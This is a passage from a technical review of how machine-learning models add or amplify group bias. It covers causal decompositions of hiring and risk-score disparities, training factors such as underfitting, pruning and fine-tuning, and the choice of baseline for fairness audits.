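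where Y is the recorded outcome. The terms in Y are the inherited bias along each route, and the terms in M are what the cut-off adds.

The proof has two steps. Every person's decision equals S + M by the definition of M, both in reality and in the imagined situations used for r₁ and r₂. Each effect is a difference between two averages, so the effect on decisions is the sum of the effects on S and M. This step is arithmetic and works for any score and any cut-off.

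The second step replaces S with Y. The best possible score for a person is the true probability P(y | x, z, w), which is also the first factor in the formula for r. Averaging the scores therefore gives the same four rates as averaging the outcomes, and each route has the same effect on the score as on the outcome.

In the doctorate example, women score 0.1 without a doctorate and 0.6 with one, while men score 0.2 without and 0.7 with. A cut-off of 0.5 selects exactly the people with a doctorate.

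| Route | Recorded outcomes | Added by the cut-off | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Indirect | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

A before-and-after comparison would show no added bias, since the gap is 0.20 both times. The split shows that the recruiters' preference for men has disappeared and the effect of unequal education has doubled. An employer who wanted to narrow the gap would have to look at the weight given to doctorates.

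(Plečko and Bareinboim's own formula for this example gives a gap of 0.40 in the decisions and amplification on both routes. It fits a graded qualification, spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.2 to 1.2 among men, but not the yes-or-no doctorate that they describe. With the graded version, the model hires 20 percent of women and 60 percent of men.)

### What the theorem assumes

The second step requires a score that equals the true probability given everything in the diagram, including sex. A model that does not receive sex as an input usually fails this condition. Ashurst and colleagues give an example in which résumé reviewers award 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model given only the degree predicts 5.6 for mathematicians, most of whom are men, and 4.4 for statisticians, most of whom are women.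 The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so bias appears to fall when measured by the total. But the whole 0.72 now comes through the degree, which contributed nothing to the gap in the reviewers' ratings. Someone who considers degrees a fair criterion could approve this model without noticing that it scores statistics lower because more women study it.

For imperfect scores, Plečko and Bareinboim add a third part to each route, the effect on the actual score minus the effect on the ideal score. This part reflects every departure from the ideal score, including those caused by missing features or poor training. An auditor needs a good estimate of the ideal score to calculate it. Plečko and Bareinboim also cover employers who use a different cut-off for each group. The decision then depends on sex as well as on the score, which creates an additional direct effect and leaves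 the other two routes unchanged.

The diagram must also be right. It rules out hidden causes that would distort the comparison, such as ambition, which could make people more likely both to finish a doctorate and to impress recruiters. If such a trait exists, the calculation includes some of its influence in the doctorate's effect. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge this limitation and note that an auditor can calculate a range of possible values under weaker assumptions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) pursues that idea.

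Even with the right diagram, estimates of the thresholding part can be unstable. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that small errors in a score can reverse decisions near the cut-off. With records of only 100 men, the estimate of their 51 percent hiring rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it will often fall below the cut-off. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take records of 10,000 men.

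### Weak and strong business necessity

US discrimination law lets an employer defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), companies that use AI often argue that they need the most accurate model and that its disparity is unavoidable. The defence can still fail if the plaintiff finds an alternative that serves the business and produces less disparity.

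Plečko and Bareinboim argue that this doctrine leaves open whether, once a court accepts the disparity that education causes in the recorded outcomes, the employer's cut-off is allowed to make it larger. They propose three sets of conditions, and a regulator would choose one for each route.

| Status of the route | Effect on the score | Effect of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No business necessity | Zero | Zero |
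| Weak business necessity | Same as on the outcome | Zero |
| Strong business necessity | Same as on the outcome | Any size |

Under strong necessity, the employer with scores of 0.51 for men and 0.49 for women may hire every man and no woman. Under weak necessity, the gap has to stay at 0.02. No single cut-off achieves this, because the employer would hire both groups, neither, or only the men. Ashurst and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to hire each person with a probability equal to their score. This keeps the average gap at 0.02 but lowers accuracy when the scores are informative. If half of all applicants score 0.9 and half score 0.1, a cut-off of 0.5 is right 90 percent of the time and randomising only 82 percent. Two identical applicants can also get different decisions. Weak necessity is therefore a demanding standard, and Plečko and Bareinboim leave regulators to decide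 when to impose it.

A model can fail the condition for routes without business necessity even when sex has no direct effect on its decisions. This happens in the doctorate example, where a direct effect of 0.10 on the score and −0.10 from the cut-off cancel out. The condition is this strict because a different cut-off could bring the direct effect back. An auditor who cares only about the current decisions should check the sum of the two effects instead.

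The auditing procedure printed in the paper also departs from the definition. For strong necessity, it requires the effect on the score to equal the effect on the decision. The two are equal only if the cut-off adds nothing, so the procedure would reject models that the definition allows.

A predictor may be unable to meet different conditions on different routes. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) studies predictors that must block the direct route while preserving the indirect one. It measures effects as rates of change, so attributes need not be categories, and proves that a predictor can meet both conditions only if the mediator has the same influence on the outcome at every value of the sensitive attribute. For example, no predictor can meet both if a doctorate helps men more than women.

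A single indirect route can also mix acceptable and unacceptable mediators. *PopResume* (2026), which audits AI résumé screeners, therefore divides the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and stand-ins for group membership, and measures an effect for each. Because the two kinds can influence each other, the result depends on which one the auditor changes first, so the paper averages over both orders.

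### Results on hospital, court and census records

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three real datasets and invented scenarios in which officials would use the results. They show the sizes of the effects only in graphs, and in the text they report the effects' directions and whether they differ significantly from zero.

The census data cover US government employees, and the hypothetical decision is whether to give a starting bonus to anyone with a better than even chance of earning over $50,000. Sex had a strong direct effect on the recorded salaries in men's favour, and the cut-off added to it. The indirect effect through mediators such as education and type of work also favoured men, but the cut-off did not change it significantly. The confounded effects were not significant. Such a bonus scheme would widen the part of the pay gap that differences in education and work do not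 explain.

In the COMPAS court data, race had no significant direct effect on actual reoffending but had a significant one on the COMPAS score. Cut-offs had a pronounced effect on all three routes. These results are evidence that the tool introduced disparity, but they do not prove that it used race as an input, because the direct route includes any influence that the recorded mediators miss. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim are not concerned by this difference, although their definition of business necessity requires the two effects to be equal.

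The hospital data come from an intensive care unit in Boston. The imagined system keeps patients in the most acute unit if their predicted risk of death or a long stay is in the top half. The direct effects put Black patients at a disadvantage, both in the outcomes and through the cut-off. The other two routes had negative effects, which the paper describes as favouring Black patients. But under the paper's own definitions, which its census example follows, negative values on these routes favour white patients. The direction of the hospital result is therefore uncertain.

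A different intensive-care study shows more clearly why it helps to trace causal routes. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) reports that the study compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia, and African-American with white patients in the United States. The mortality gaps had opposite directions in the two countries, but splitting them by causal route revealed consistent mechanisms.

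### Language models that invent the whole person

An ordinary classifier predicts one outcome for people whose other characteristics come from the data. A language model that writes a story about a person also makes up that person's education and income. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the split to this case by replacing the real world with the model in stages. The model first generates only the outcome, then the mediators as well, and finally everything. The change at each stage is the bias that replacement adds. With an ordinary classifier, only the first stage can add bias.

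Plečko tested ten open-weight models against three US surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people from each. The largest differences were on particular causal routes. In the drug-use survey, the direct route made members of minorities 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to use marijuana every month (±1.8, a 95 percent interval). When Google's Gemma 3 27B generated the education, income and drug use, the same route made them 4.3 points more likely (±2.9).

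Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B reversed two routes in the diabetes survey. The figures are percentage-point differences between minority and white respondents, and each total is the sum of the three routes.

| | Survey | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +5.7 | −1.8 |
| Indirect | +2.7 | −6.3 |
| Confounded | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Total | +3.2 | −9.7 |

The totals would show only that the model reversed the disparity. Splitting the disparity by causal route shows that most of the reversal is in the direct and indirect effects, so correcting the ages of the people the model describes would not fix it.

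Across all the surveys, routes and stages, the models amplified between 15 and 44 percent of the effects and reversed between 7 and 44 percent. These shares are less reliable than the individual cases because they are calculated without the margins of error. For example, the indirect effect on marijuana use was +0.2 points in the survey (±0.7) and −0.4 with Gemma (±1.8). This counts as a reversal by Plečko's rule, although neither figure differs clearly from zero.

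### The cost of needing a diagram

Data alone rarely settle which diagram is right. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) used three standard programs to infer causal diagrams from the Adult census data. The first found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect routes, including through marital status and working hours. The second kept a path from sex but found none from race. The third could confirm only a path from marital status and left the influence of sex, race and age unresolved. An auditor who used only the second diagram might conclude that race has no effect on income, when the program had only failed to find an effect in the available variables.

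The choice of causal model can also reverse the sign of a result. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two causal models, one with a direct arrow from sex to the outcome and one without. At a cut-off of 0.70, the estimated causal gap between women and men was −0.150 with the arrow and +0.037 without it.

This disagreement does not affect the total effect of the cut-off, which is the gap in decisions minus the gap in average scores and requires no diagram. A diagram is needed only to divide that total, and the inherited gap, among the routes. Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors repeat the analysis with every plausible diagram and record whether each finding is stable, sensitive to the assumptions or unresolved. For the Adult data, two of the three programs would support a direct effect of sex, while the effect of race would remain open.

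## How training adds bias

A cut-off widens a disparity after a model has calculated its scores. Other causes operate while the model is learning. To isolate one of them, researchers change a single part of the training, such as the size of the model or the amount of data, and keep the rest the same.

### Models that are too simple

A model underfits when it is too simple to capture the patterns in its training data. Developers often simplify models on purpose, because a very flexible model also learns chance patterns in the data and then does worse on new cases. The usual method is regularisation, which limits or penalises the model's complexity. Cunningham and Delany argue that if few people in a small group have the favourable label, a model simplified in this way tends to miss them.

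Simple and complex versions of the same kind of model can add different amounts of bias. On the Adult data, a gradient boosting model with 5 trees predicted a high income for too few women. A version with 50 trees made the same error to a lesser degree and was only one percentage point more accurate. On the records of reoffending, a decision tree with 30 leaves was more accurate on new cases than one with over 1,300, but it underestimated reoffending by white defendants more. A developer who chose between these two decision trees by accuracy would pick the one with the larger underestimation.

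Cunningham and Delany also added an invented group to two small datasets, to separate the effect of the group from the effect of a rare outcome. In one version, the group made up 30 percent of the people with each label. Stronger regularisation of a neural network reduced favourable predictions by about the same factor for the group as for everyone. In another version, the group made up 15 percent of the people with the favourable label and 30 percent of the rest, and its favourable predictions fell further than the overall number. So underfitting made favourable predictions rarer for everyone, but it widened the relative disparity only where the labels already contained one. The evidence is thin because each test set had only about ten group members with the favourable label, so one changed prediction moves the group's underestimation score by about 0.1.

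Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, used a larger synthetic dataset of 5,000 university applicants, half of them in a disadvantaged group. They varied the conditions separately and took the median of 20 runs. The disadvantaged group's underestimation score fell when they added noise to the applicants' test scores, strengthened the regularisation, or lowered both the admission rate and the group's share of admissions. Noise matters because simple models do best on unpredictable outcomes. The score covers only one group, so it does not show how the gap between the two groups changed.

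One repair was to add artificial admitted applicants from the disadvantaged group, made by copying real applicants and changing either the decision or the group. Doubling the number of admitted applicants this way gave erratic results, with underestimation scores from 0.21 to 3.3 for one version of the method. Using the training data to choose how many applicants to add brought the score close to 1.

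### Rare outcomes and small samples

O'Neill and Costello report results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on the Adult data. It predicted a high income for 25 percent of men, although 30 percent had one, and for 9 percent of women, although 12 percent had one. The predicted rate was 17 percent below the actual rate for men and 25 percent below it for women.

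Measures of added bias conflict for this result. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's drops from 0.40 to 0.36, so the change in differential fairness would probably be positive. But the gap between the rates narrows from 0.18 to 0.16, so the attribute-to-task score would be negative. The rates are also rounded to whole percentages, so the women's rate could have fallen by anywhere from 17 to 32 percent and the men's by 14 to 20 percent.

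O'Neill and Costello attribute the pattern partly to small samples. A model effectively compares each new person with the few people in the training data who have similar features. If K of N such people have a high income and nothing else is known, the best estimate of the new person's chance of having one is (K + 1)/(N + 2). This gives 0.94 for 16 out of 16 men and 0.83 for 4 out of 4 women. The estimate is lower for women even though everyone in both samples has a high income.

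This cannot change a decision made with a cut-off of 0.5, because (K + 1)/(N + 2) is above one half exactly when K/N is. Their other explanation does apply to such decisions. When the features are only weakly related to income, a majority vote among a few similar people predicts a rare outcome less often than it occurs. Three people drawn at random from a group in which 30 percent have high incomes will have a high-income majority 22 percent of the time, compared with only 4 percent for a group in which 12 percent do.

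Their tests on more than 70 subsets of the Adult and COMPAS data fit this second explanation better. The correlation between the rate of the outcome in a subset and underprediction was 0.50 on Adult and 0.86 on COMPAS. Adding a term for small samples changed these correlations only to 0.56 and 0.85.

### Many weak features

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines amplification without reference to groups, as the average of the prediction minus the label. If half of the cases have a positive label and a model predicts it for 60 percent, the amplification is 0.10. The difference between the value for men and the value for women would be the change in the parity gap, but the paper's experiments do not include this comparison.

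Some of this bias cannot be removed without reducing accuracy. Suppose 75 percent of cases have the label and the two classes' average features are only half a standard deviation apart. Under the paper's assumptions, the most accurate rule gives the label to about 99 percent of cases. If exactly half the cases have the label, the most accurate rule has no such bias. Leino and colleagues could therefore use evenly divided data to isolate the bias that comes from learning.

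In one study, researchers simulated data with one strong feature pointing to each class and many weak, noisy features all pointing to the same class. They trained logistic regression on it by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps using a few examples at a time. This gave the weak features too much weight, and the errors added up because these features all favoured the same class. With 1,000 weak features, the model predicted that class 24 percentage points too often. The bias shrank with more training data. It was also smaller when the researchers fitted logistic regression with a different optimisation method, which is good evidence that gradient descent contributes to the bias.

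The repair keeps only the features with the strongest influence towards each class. Leino and colleagues choose the number of features that minimises bias without reducing accuracy on the training data. The table gives some of their results, with bias in percentage points and accuracy in percent.

| | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA portraits, "attractive" | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
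| Prostate data | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Arcene data | 2.7 | 1.2 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Colon data | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Simulated data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

The improvement on the prostate data is less impressive than it looks, because the original model had failed to learn and put almost every case in one class. The method barely helped on the simulated data, which Leino and colleagues had designed to contain the problem. Although regularisation can add bias, it can also reduce it. On the simulated data, a form that pushes many weights to zero reduced the bias much more than the method did, to 5.7 points, though accuracy fell to 71.4 percent.

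A measure that compares groups might give different results. If the CelebA model overpredicted "attractive" by the same number of percentage points for men and women, the gap between them would not change. Weak features widen the gap only if they raise one group's predictions more than the other's.

### Groups that are easy to recognise

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest set of controlled experiments. The researchers used small pictures from Fashion MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) and CIFAR-100 (100 kinds). For all but the last experiment, they divided the kinds at random into a positive and a negative class, and created two groups by inverting some of the pictures. A network can easily recognise inversion, which has nothing to do with what a picture shows.

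Hall and colleagues used a number ε to set the bias in the data, inverting 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. With ε = 0.3, they inverted 20 percent of the positive pictures and 80 percent of the negative ones, so the positive label is 60 percentage points more common among the ordinary pictures than among the inverted ones. In most experiments they trained 20 networks for each setting, then calculated the attribute-to-task score on new pictures.

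The scores appear in graphs, and the design limits them to at most 1/2 − ε (0.20 when ε = 0.3), which is what a network that used only inversion would score. This limit is zero at ε = 1/2, where the data are already as biased as possible, so there was no amplification there. The zero score at ε = 0 is not informative either, because the score cannot detect a new disparity between groups with equal label rates. Between these extremes, the networks consistently amplified the bias.

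Hall and colleagues then varied the training:

- **Size and regularisation.** Amplification was lowest at a middle level of complexity. Small networks probably relied on inversion because it was easy to detect, while large ones could use inversion as well as the object. Accuracy was highest with a regularisation setting of 0.00019, and amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Slightly more regularisation than is best for accuracy therefore reduced bias, but much more increased it, as in Cunningham and Delany's experiments.
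- **Amount of data.** Amplification was highest with a moderately small training set. It fell with more data, but also with very little data, perhaps because the networks then failed to learn the link between group and label.
- **Overconfidence.** The relationship was weak. In large networks, amplification and overconfidence rose together, but in small ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.
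- **Training time.** Amplification was strongest early in training and mostly declined afterwards. The networks soon classified the pictures that fitted the pattern correctly, and learned the exceptions much more slowly.

To find out why the early bias was so strong, the researchers swapped the roles of object and inversion. The network now had to predict whether a picture was inverted, and the object in the picture determined its group. Early in training, the network reduced the bias instead of amplifying it.

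Their last experiment tested the same explanation more directly. They blended two photographs from CIFAR-10, one that determined the label and one that determined the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks reduced the bias when the group's photograph was faint. The score began to rise once that photograph was the more visible of the two, and became positive as the photograph got even clearer. Only the visibility changed, so this is strong evidence that networks amplify bias when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

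Other measures would probably give similar results here. The attribute-to-task score is half the change in the parity gap, and because the classes and groups are about equal in size, a wider gap normally comes with a more unequal ratio. With real data, a developer may not know how easily a model can recognise a person's sex or race, and finding out may require building a model that predicts those attributes.

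### Learning the majority first

Early bias can also arise simply because one group is much larger than the other. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) divide the error that training minimises into a majority part and a minority part. If the minority is small, its part has little influence on the direction of training. Let τ be an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority part, and δ a lower limit on the curvature of the majority part near its solutions. They prove that if both parts are smooth and τ is small enough, every solution for the full data lies within 4τ/δ of a solution for the majority alone.

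Training leads to almost the same weights with or without the minority, and the adjustment for the minority comes late. In one experiment to measure the delay, a network was trained on the majority in a set of pictures where the minority was about 3 percent, then on all the pictures. The network's weights had to change by only 0.6 percent, but this took an average of 469 passes through the data. The disparity in predictions may settle sooner than the weights, so an auditor would not necessarily need to wait 469 passes.

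### One model for everyone or one for each group

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare one model trained on all groups with separate models trained on each group. In each case, they calculate the difference between the groups' average errors on new cases. They say the shared model amplifies bias if this difference is larger for it than for the separate models.

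The theory covers ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. One version, a simplified model of a neural network, first mixes the features at random. The number of mixtures represents the network's size. These models are simple enough for exact formulas.

An invented example shows how a shared model can create a disparity. For a majority of 80 percent of workers, output rises by one unit for each unit of a test score. For the remaining 20 percent, output doesn't depend on the score. Output and score both average zero, the scores have a variance of 1, and there is no noise. Separate models would have slopes of 1 and 0 and make no errors. A shared model without a penalty has a slope of 0.8, so its mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 for the majority and 0.8² = 0.64 for the minority, a difference of 0.60.

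Comparing predictions with labels would reveal no added bias, because the average prediction and the average label are both zero in each group. Subramonian and colleagues use as their baseline how much harder one group is to predict than the other, whereas label-based measures use how much more often one group has the favourable outcome. With the first baseline, a model that copied biased labels perfectly would have no difference in error between the groups.

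A shared model can also reduce the difference. If the slope is the same in both groups but the outcomes are noisy, a separate model for the minority is less accurate because it learns from fewer people. A shared model gives both groups the same, better estimate.

The theory mainly predicts that the outcome depends on the model's size and penalty as well as on the data. There may be a best amount of regularisation or training time for avoiding amplification, and enlarging the model does not always remove the difference in errors. Subramonian and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data and on coloured handwritten digits. On the digits, the shared model reduced the difference. Hall and colleagues found something similar to the predicted best amount of regularisation, although their measure could give a different result in any particular case.

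### Pruning

Developers often make a network smaller and faster by pruning it, which means setting most of its weights to zero. Hooker and colleagues had found that pruned networks do worse on unusual cases, many of them from marginalised groups. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) tested how much pruning it takes to cause this. They trained networks to recognise 40 attributes in CelebA portraits, such as "wavy hair", and removed between 80 and 99.5 percent of the weights.

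Their measure is a version of the 2017 measure with the test labels as its baseline. For an attribute linked to men, it is men's share of the people predicted to have the attribute minus their share of the people who have it. Networks with up to about 90 percent of their weights removed added little more bias than the full network. The increase was slight between 90 and 95 percent and clear above that. The problem would not have shown up in accuracy, which was 90.4 percent for the full network and 91.1 percent with 99.5 percent of the weights removed.

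The full network's training affected amplification as much as pruning did. A network trained on all 40 attributes together had an amplification of 0.04 for "oval face" with respect to men, while one trained only on this attribute had 0.15. Pruning had little further effect on networks trained on one attribute. Learning many attributes may force a network to use more varied features, an advantage it loses when few weights remain.

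The parity gap might not show this increase, because pruned networks predicted rare attributes less often. On average, the full network predicted an attribute's less common value 90 percent as often as it occurred, and networks with 99.5 percent of their weights removed predicted it 81 percent as often. For example, if an attribute occurs in 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women, in equal groups, and a pruned network predicts it for 25 and 7 percent, men's share of the people with the attribute rises from 0.75 in the data to 0.78 in the predictions, but the gap between the two groups' rates narrows from 0.20 to 0.18.

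Iofinova and colleagues reset each attribute's cut-off so that the network predicted the attribute as often as it occurred in a separate set of pictures. This almost eliminated bias amplification in networks pruned of up to 90 percent of their weights, and it required no information about which group anyone belonged to. For the most heavily pruned network, using correct labels in place of the 5 percent of predictions about which the full network had been least certain reduced amplification by 23 percent.

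They also found that the most heavily pruned networks were less overconfident than the full one, despite adding more bias. Given this finding and the mixed results of Hall and colleagues, overconfidence is a poor sign of added bias.

### Training language models

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Either stage can add bias. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models, and proposes a training method that guards against the worst case. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined models that classify the sentiment of Bengali text. Some favoured different groups depending on the fine-tuning data, but others had biases that the data alone could not explain.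 Models based on BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali, were consistently biased less often than those based on a multilingual model.

The biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the measure and the starting point. They measured the differences in true-positive rates between men and women, how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence about gender to an alternative, and a broader index of social bias called SOFA. They generated biographies in two ways, "continued openings" and "examples". For "examples", they gave the model a few complete human-written biographies as a guide.

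| | True-positive-rate measure | Stereotype preferred | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3 | 55.6% | 0.43 |
| After human biographies | 13.2 | 57.8% | 0.51 |
| Continued openings, round 1 | 15.8 | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Continued openings, round 5 | 19.4 | 55.6% | 1.02 |
| Examples, round 5 | 13.5 | 58.8% | 0.71 |

After five rounds of continued openings, two measures had risen sharply, but the preference for stereotypes was back at its original level. The percentages in the stereotype column are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs. Chance alone can easily move the result of a test that size by 3 points, so the stereotype result is weak evidence either way. With examples, only SOFA stayed clearly above the level it had after the human biographies.

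Almost a third of the rise from 10.3 to 19.4 happened before the model was trained on any of its own text, so an auditor who used the original model as the baseline would wrongly attribute the whole rise to synthetic data. Even the model trained once on human biographies is an imperfect baseline, because the later models had more training. A better baseline is a model trained on the human biographies for as many rounds as the later models, which the experiment's design includes.

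The measured effect of training on bias can also depend on how the tester asks the question. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) measured the traits that a model associates with speakers of different dialects. Fine-tuning reduced the overall bias when the model judged each text separately. When the model compared texts side by side, fine-tuning reduced the differences for some traits, such as determination and aggression, but increased them for others, such as intelligence and laziness.

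Preference training teaches a model from people's choices between possible answers. *Aligning to What?* (2025) compares biases before and after one such method, direct preference optimisation, using two preference datasets. It measures overt bias separately from covert bias, which appears in how a model responds to a dialect. The two may change differently, because human raters can spot and reject an open stereotype more easily than a slightly harsher judgement of someone's dialect.

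*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of one change in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on 8,978 examples, and another on the same examples with language errors inserted into the prompts. They compared the two fine-tuned models with each other because fine-tuning also changes things unrelated to the errors, such as the length of the answers. If fine-tuning raised gender bias equally in both models, comparing the model trained on the errors with the original would wrongly suggest that the errors caused the increase.

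## Choosing the baseline and allowing for chance

Model A's added bias is zero when measured against the recruiters' labels, but 0.20 when measured against those of the impartial panel imagined earlier, which would have chosen 60 women. The measured value therefore depends on what the auditor compares the predictions with. It also depends on chance, because different test cases or a different random start to training would have given a different number.

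### The quality behind the label

Yeom and Tschantz (2021) separate the label from the construct, the quality that ought to decide the case. Their paper, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, is the published version of an earlier one and takes this distinction from Friedler and colleagues. A judge sentencing a defendant wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested past defendants again. A university wants students who will succeed, and its records show who graduated within six years.

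They say that a model exhibits disparity amplification if the gap in its predictions is larger than the gap in the construct, Y′:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | man) − P(Y′ = 1 | woman)|.

Their argument has four premises:

1. Only a gap of at least the same size in the construct can justify a gap in the predictions.
2. A good fairness test fails every model that amplifies disparity and passes every model that predicts the construct perfectly.
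3. If the labels match the construct for everyone, equalized odds is a good test. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get".
4. If the construct has the same distribution in every group, demographic parity is a good test. This assumption is "we're all equal".

Yeom and Tschantz conclude that people who favour different tests may agree about what discrimination is and disagree only about how the labels relate to the truth.

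The third premise depends on the earlier result that a model with equalized odds never has a larger gap than the labels. If the labels are accurate, their gap is the true gap, so such a model cannot amplify it. For the fourth premise, if the true gap is zero, any gap in the predictions exceeds it, so only demographic parity avoids amplification.

Using a test under the wrong assumption can allow amplification or reduce accuracy. Model A meets equalized odds perfectly, but if the panel is right, its whole gap of 0.20 is amplification. Demographic parity never allows amplification, whatever the truth, but it lowers accuracy when the groups really differ. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the average of the two groups' accuracies is then at most 1 minus half the true gap. If the recruiters' labels are correct, a model that hires men and women at equal rates can classify at most 90 percent of the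 applicants correctly.

### The in-between case

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption holds in practice. They therefore suppose that a share α of the recorded gap is real, with α between 0 and 1. A model passes their α-disparity test if

gap in predictions ≤ α × gap in labels,

where both gaps are sizes without a sign. With α = 0 this is demographic parity. With α = 1 it asks whether the gap grew between the labels and the predictions, which is the usual test for added bias.

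Suppose the panel finds that the recruiters should have chosen 50 women. The true gap is then 0.10, and with α = 0.5, Model A fails with a gap of 0.20 and Model D passes with a gap of zero. An auditor who sets α too high allows some amplification, while one who sets it too low loses accuracy. With α = 0 in this example, no permitted model could be right more than 95 percent of the time.

The data do not contain α, so Yeom and Tschantz would set it through social research and public debate. Until then, an auditor can report the smallest α at which a model passes, which is the predicted gap divided by the recorded one. This value is 1 for Model A and 0.75 for the stricter model that hires 30 men and 15 women. For Model B it is 2, so Model B amplifies disparity unless the true gap is at least twice the recorded one.

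The test ignores the direction of a gap, so it can pass a model that favours the wrong group. If the panel found that the recruiters should have chosen 40 men and 60 women, the true gap would be as large as the recorded one but in women's favour. α would then equal 1, and Model A would pass.

### Objections to the premises

Yeom and Tschantz themselves point out exceptions to the first premise. Widening a disparity that benefits an oppressed group may be fair if it corrects a historical wrong. Some aims, such as adequate representation of a group, do not correspond to any quality of individuals. A model can also avoid amplification but reach its results in an unacceptable way.

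Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that the true gap may itself be unjust. They distinguish people's potential at birth from the abilities they have developed by the time they are judged, and call what comes between the two "life's bias". For example, applicants from poorer families may have had to take odd jobs while others did unpaid internships. An accurate label records the resulting difference in skill, so a model that copies it amplifies nothing by Yeom and Tschantz's definition, but the whole gap counts as an addition if the baseline is potential.

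They take a lending example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have a lower recorded repayment rate than men. One possible reason is that lenders let men pay late without recording a default, which makes the labels wrong. Another is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the labels are right, but women are no more responsible for the difference than they would be if the lenders' leniency had caused it.

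Life's bias is not necessarily unjust, however. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do no wrong by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and produces a difference in ability. Theories of justice disagree about such cases, so the choice of baseline depends on values as well as facts. Hertweck and colleagues also use counterexamples to argue that equal rates are not always the right requirement, even where groups have equal potential and injustice caused the difference.

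The assumptions about labels and groups are also open to doubt. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that the police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime, so recorded reoffending is probably a biased label. Acting on the assumption that groups are equal is also legally risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case behind the Ricci dataset, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer broke discrimination law when it discarded the results of a job-related test because scores differed by race.

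Researchers usually cannot check for disparity amplification directly, because they cannot observe the construct. Yeom and Tschantz accept this and use the concept mainly to decide which ordinary test suits each situation.

### No amplification but unequal errors

Wang and Russakovsky tested directional bias amplification on COMPAS risk scores for two racial groups, using recorded reoffending as the baseline. The attribute-to-task score was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk", but the groups' false-positive rates differed widely at every realistic cut-off.

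An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group reoffend and 40 of 100 in a second group do, and a tool rates 50 people in the first group and 40 in the second as high risk. The gap between the groups is 0.10 in both the reoffending rates and the tool's ratings, so the added bias is zero. If 70 percent of the people rated high risk in each group reoffend, the tool has wrongly flagged 15 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend (30 percent) and 12 of the 60 in the second (20 percent).

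Wang and Russakovsky attribute the low amplification to the tool's calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. This can only be part of the explanation, because Yeom and Tschantz show that calibration keeps the groups' average scores in line with the outcomes but does not limit the gap between the groups after a cut-off is applied. The scale of the measure probably matters too. The measure is half the change in the gap, and the recorded gap was 14.3 percentage points in the COMPAS records that Tokas and colleagues used. A cut-off that rated nobody high risk would remove that gap entirely, but the measure would still be only −0.07.

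Wang and Russakovsky conclude that a lack of amplification is not evidence of fairness in risk prediction. The labels come from arrest records, so a model that matches them may perpetuate past injustice. A person's risk can also change, so a court that treats it as fixed may miss a chance to reduce it.

### One set of outputs, four baselines

Some tasks have no correct answer to use as a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky gave FitBERT, a version of BERT that fills in blanks, 20 sentence patterns such as "[he/she] is a new [occupation]". They measured which pronoun it tended to choose for each of 32 occupations, and which occupations it tended to choose for each pronoun. Then they scored its outputs against several baselines.

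| Baseline | Task-to-attribute | Attribute-to-task |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally common | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| Counts from English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | −0.000 ± 0.004 |
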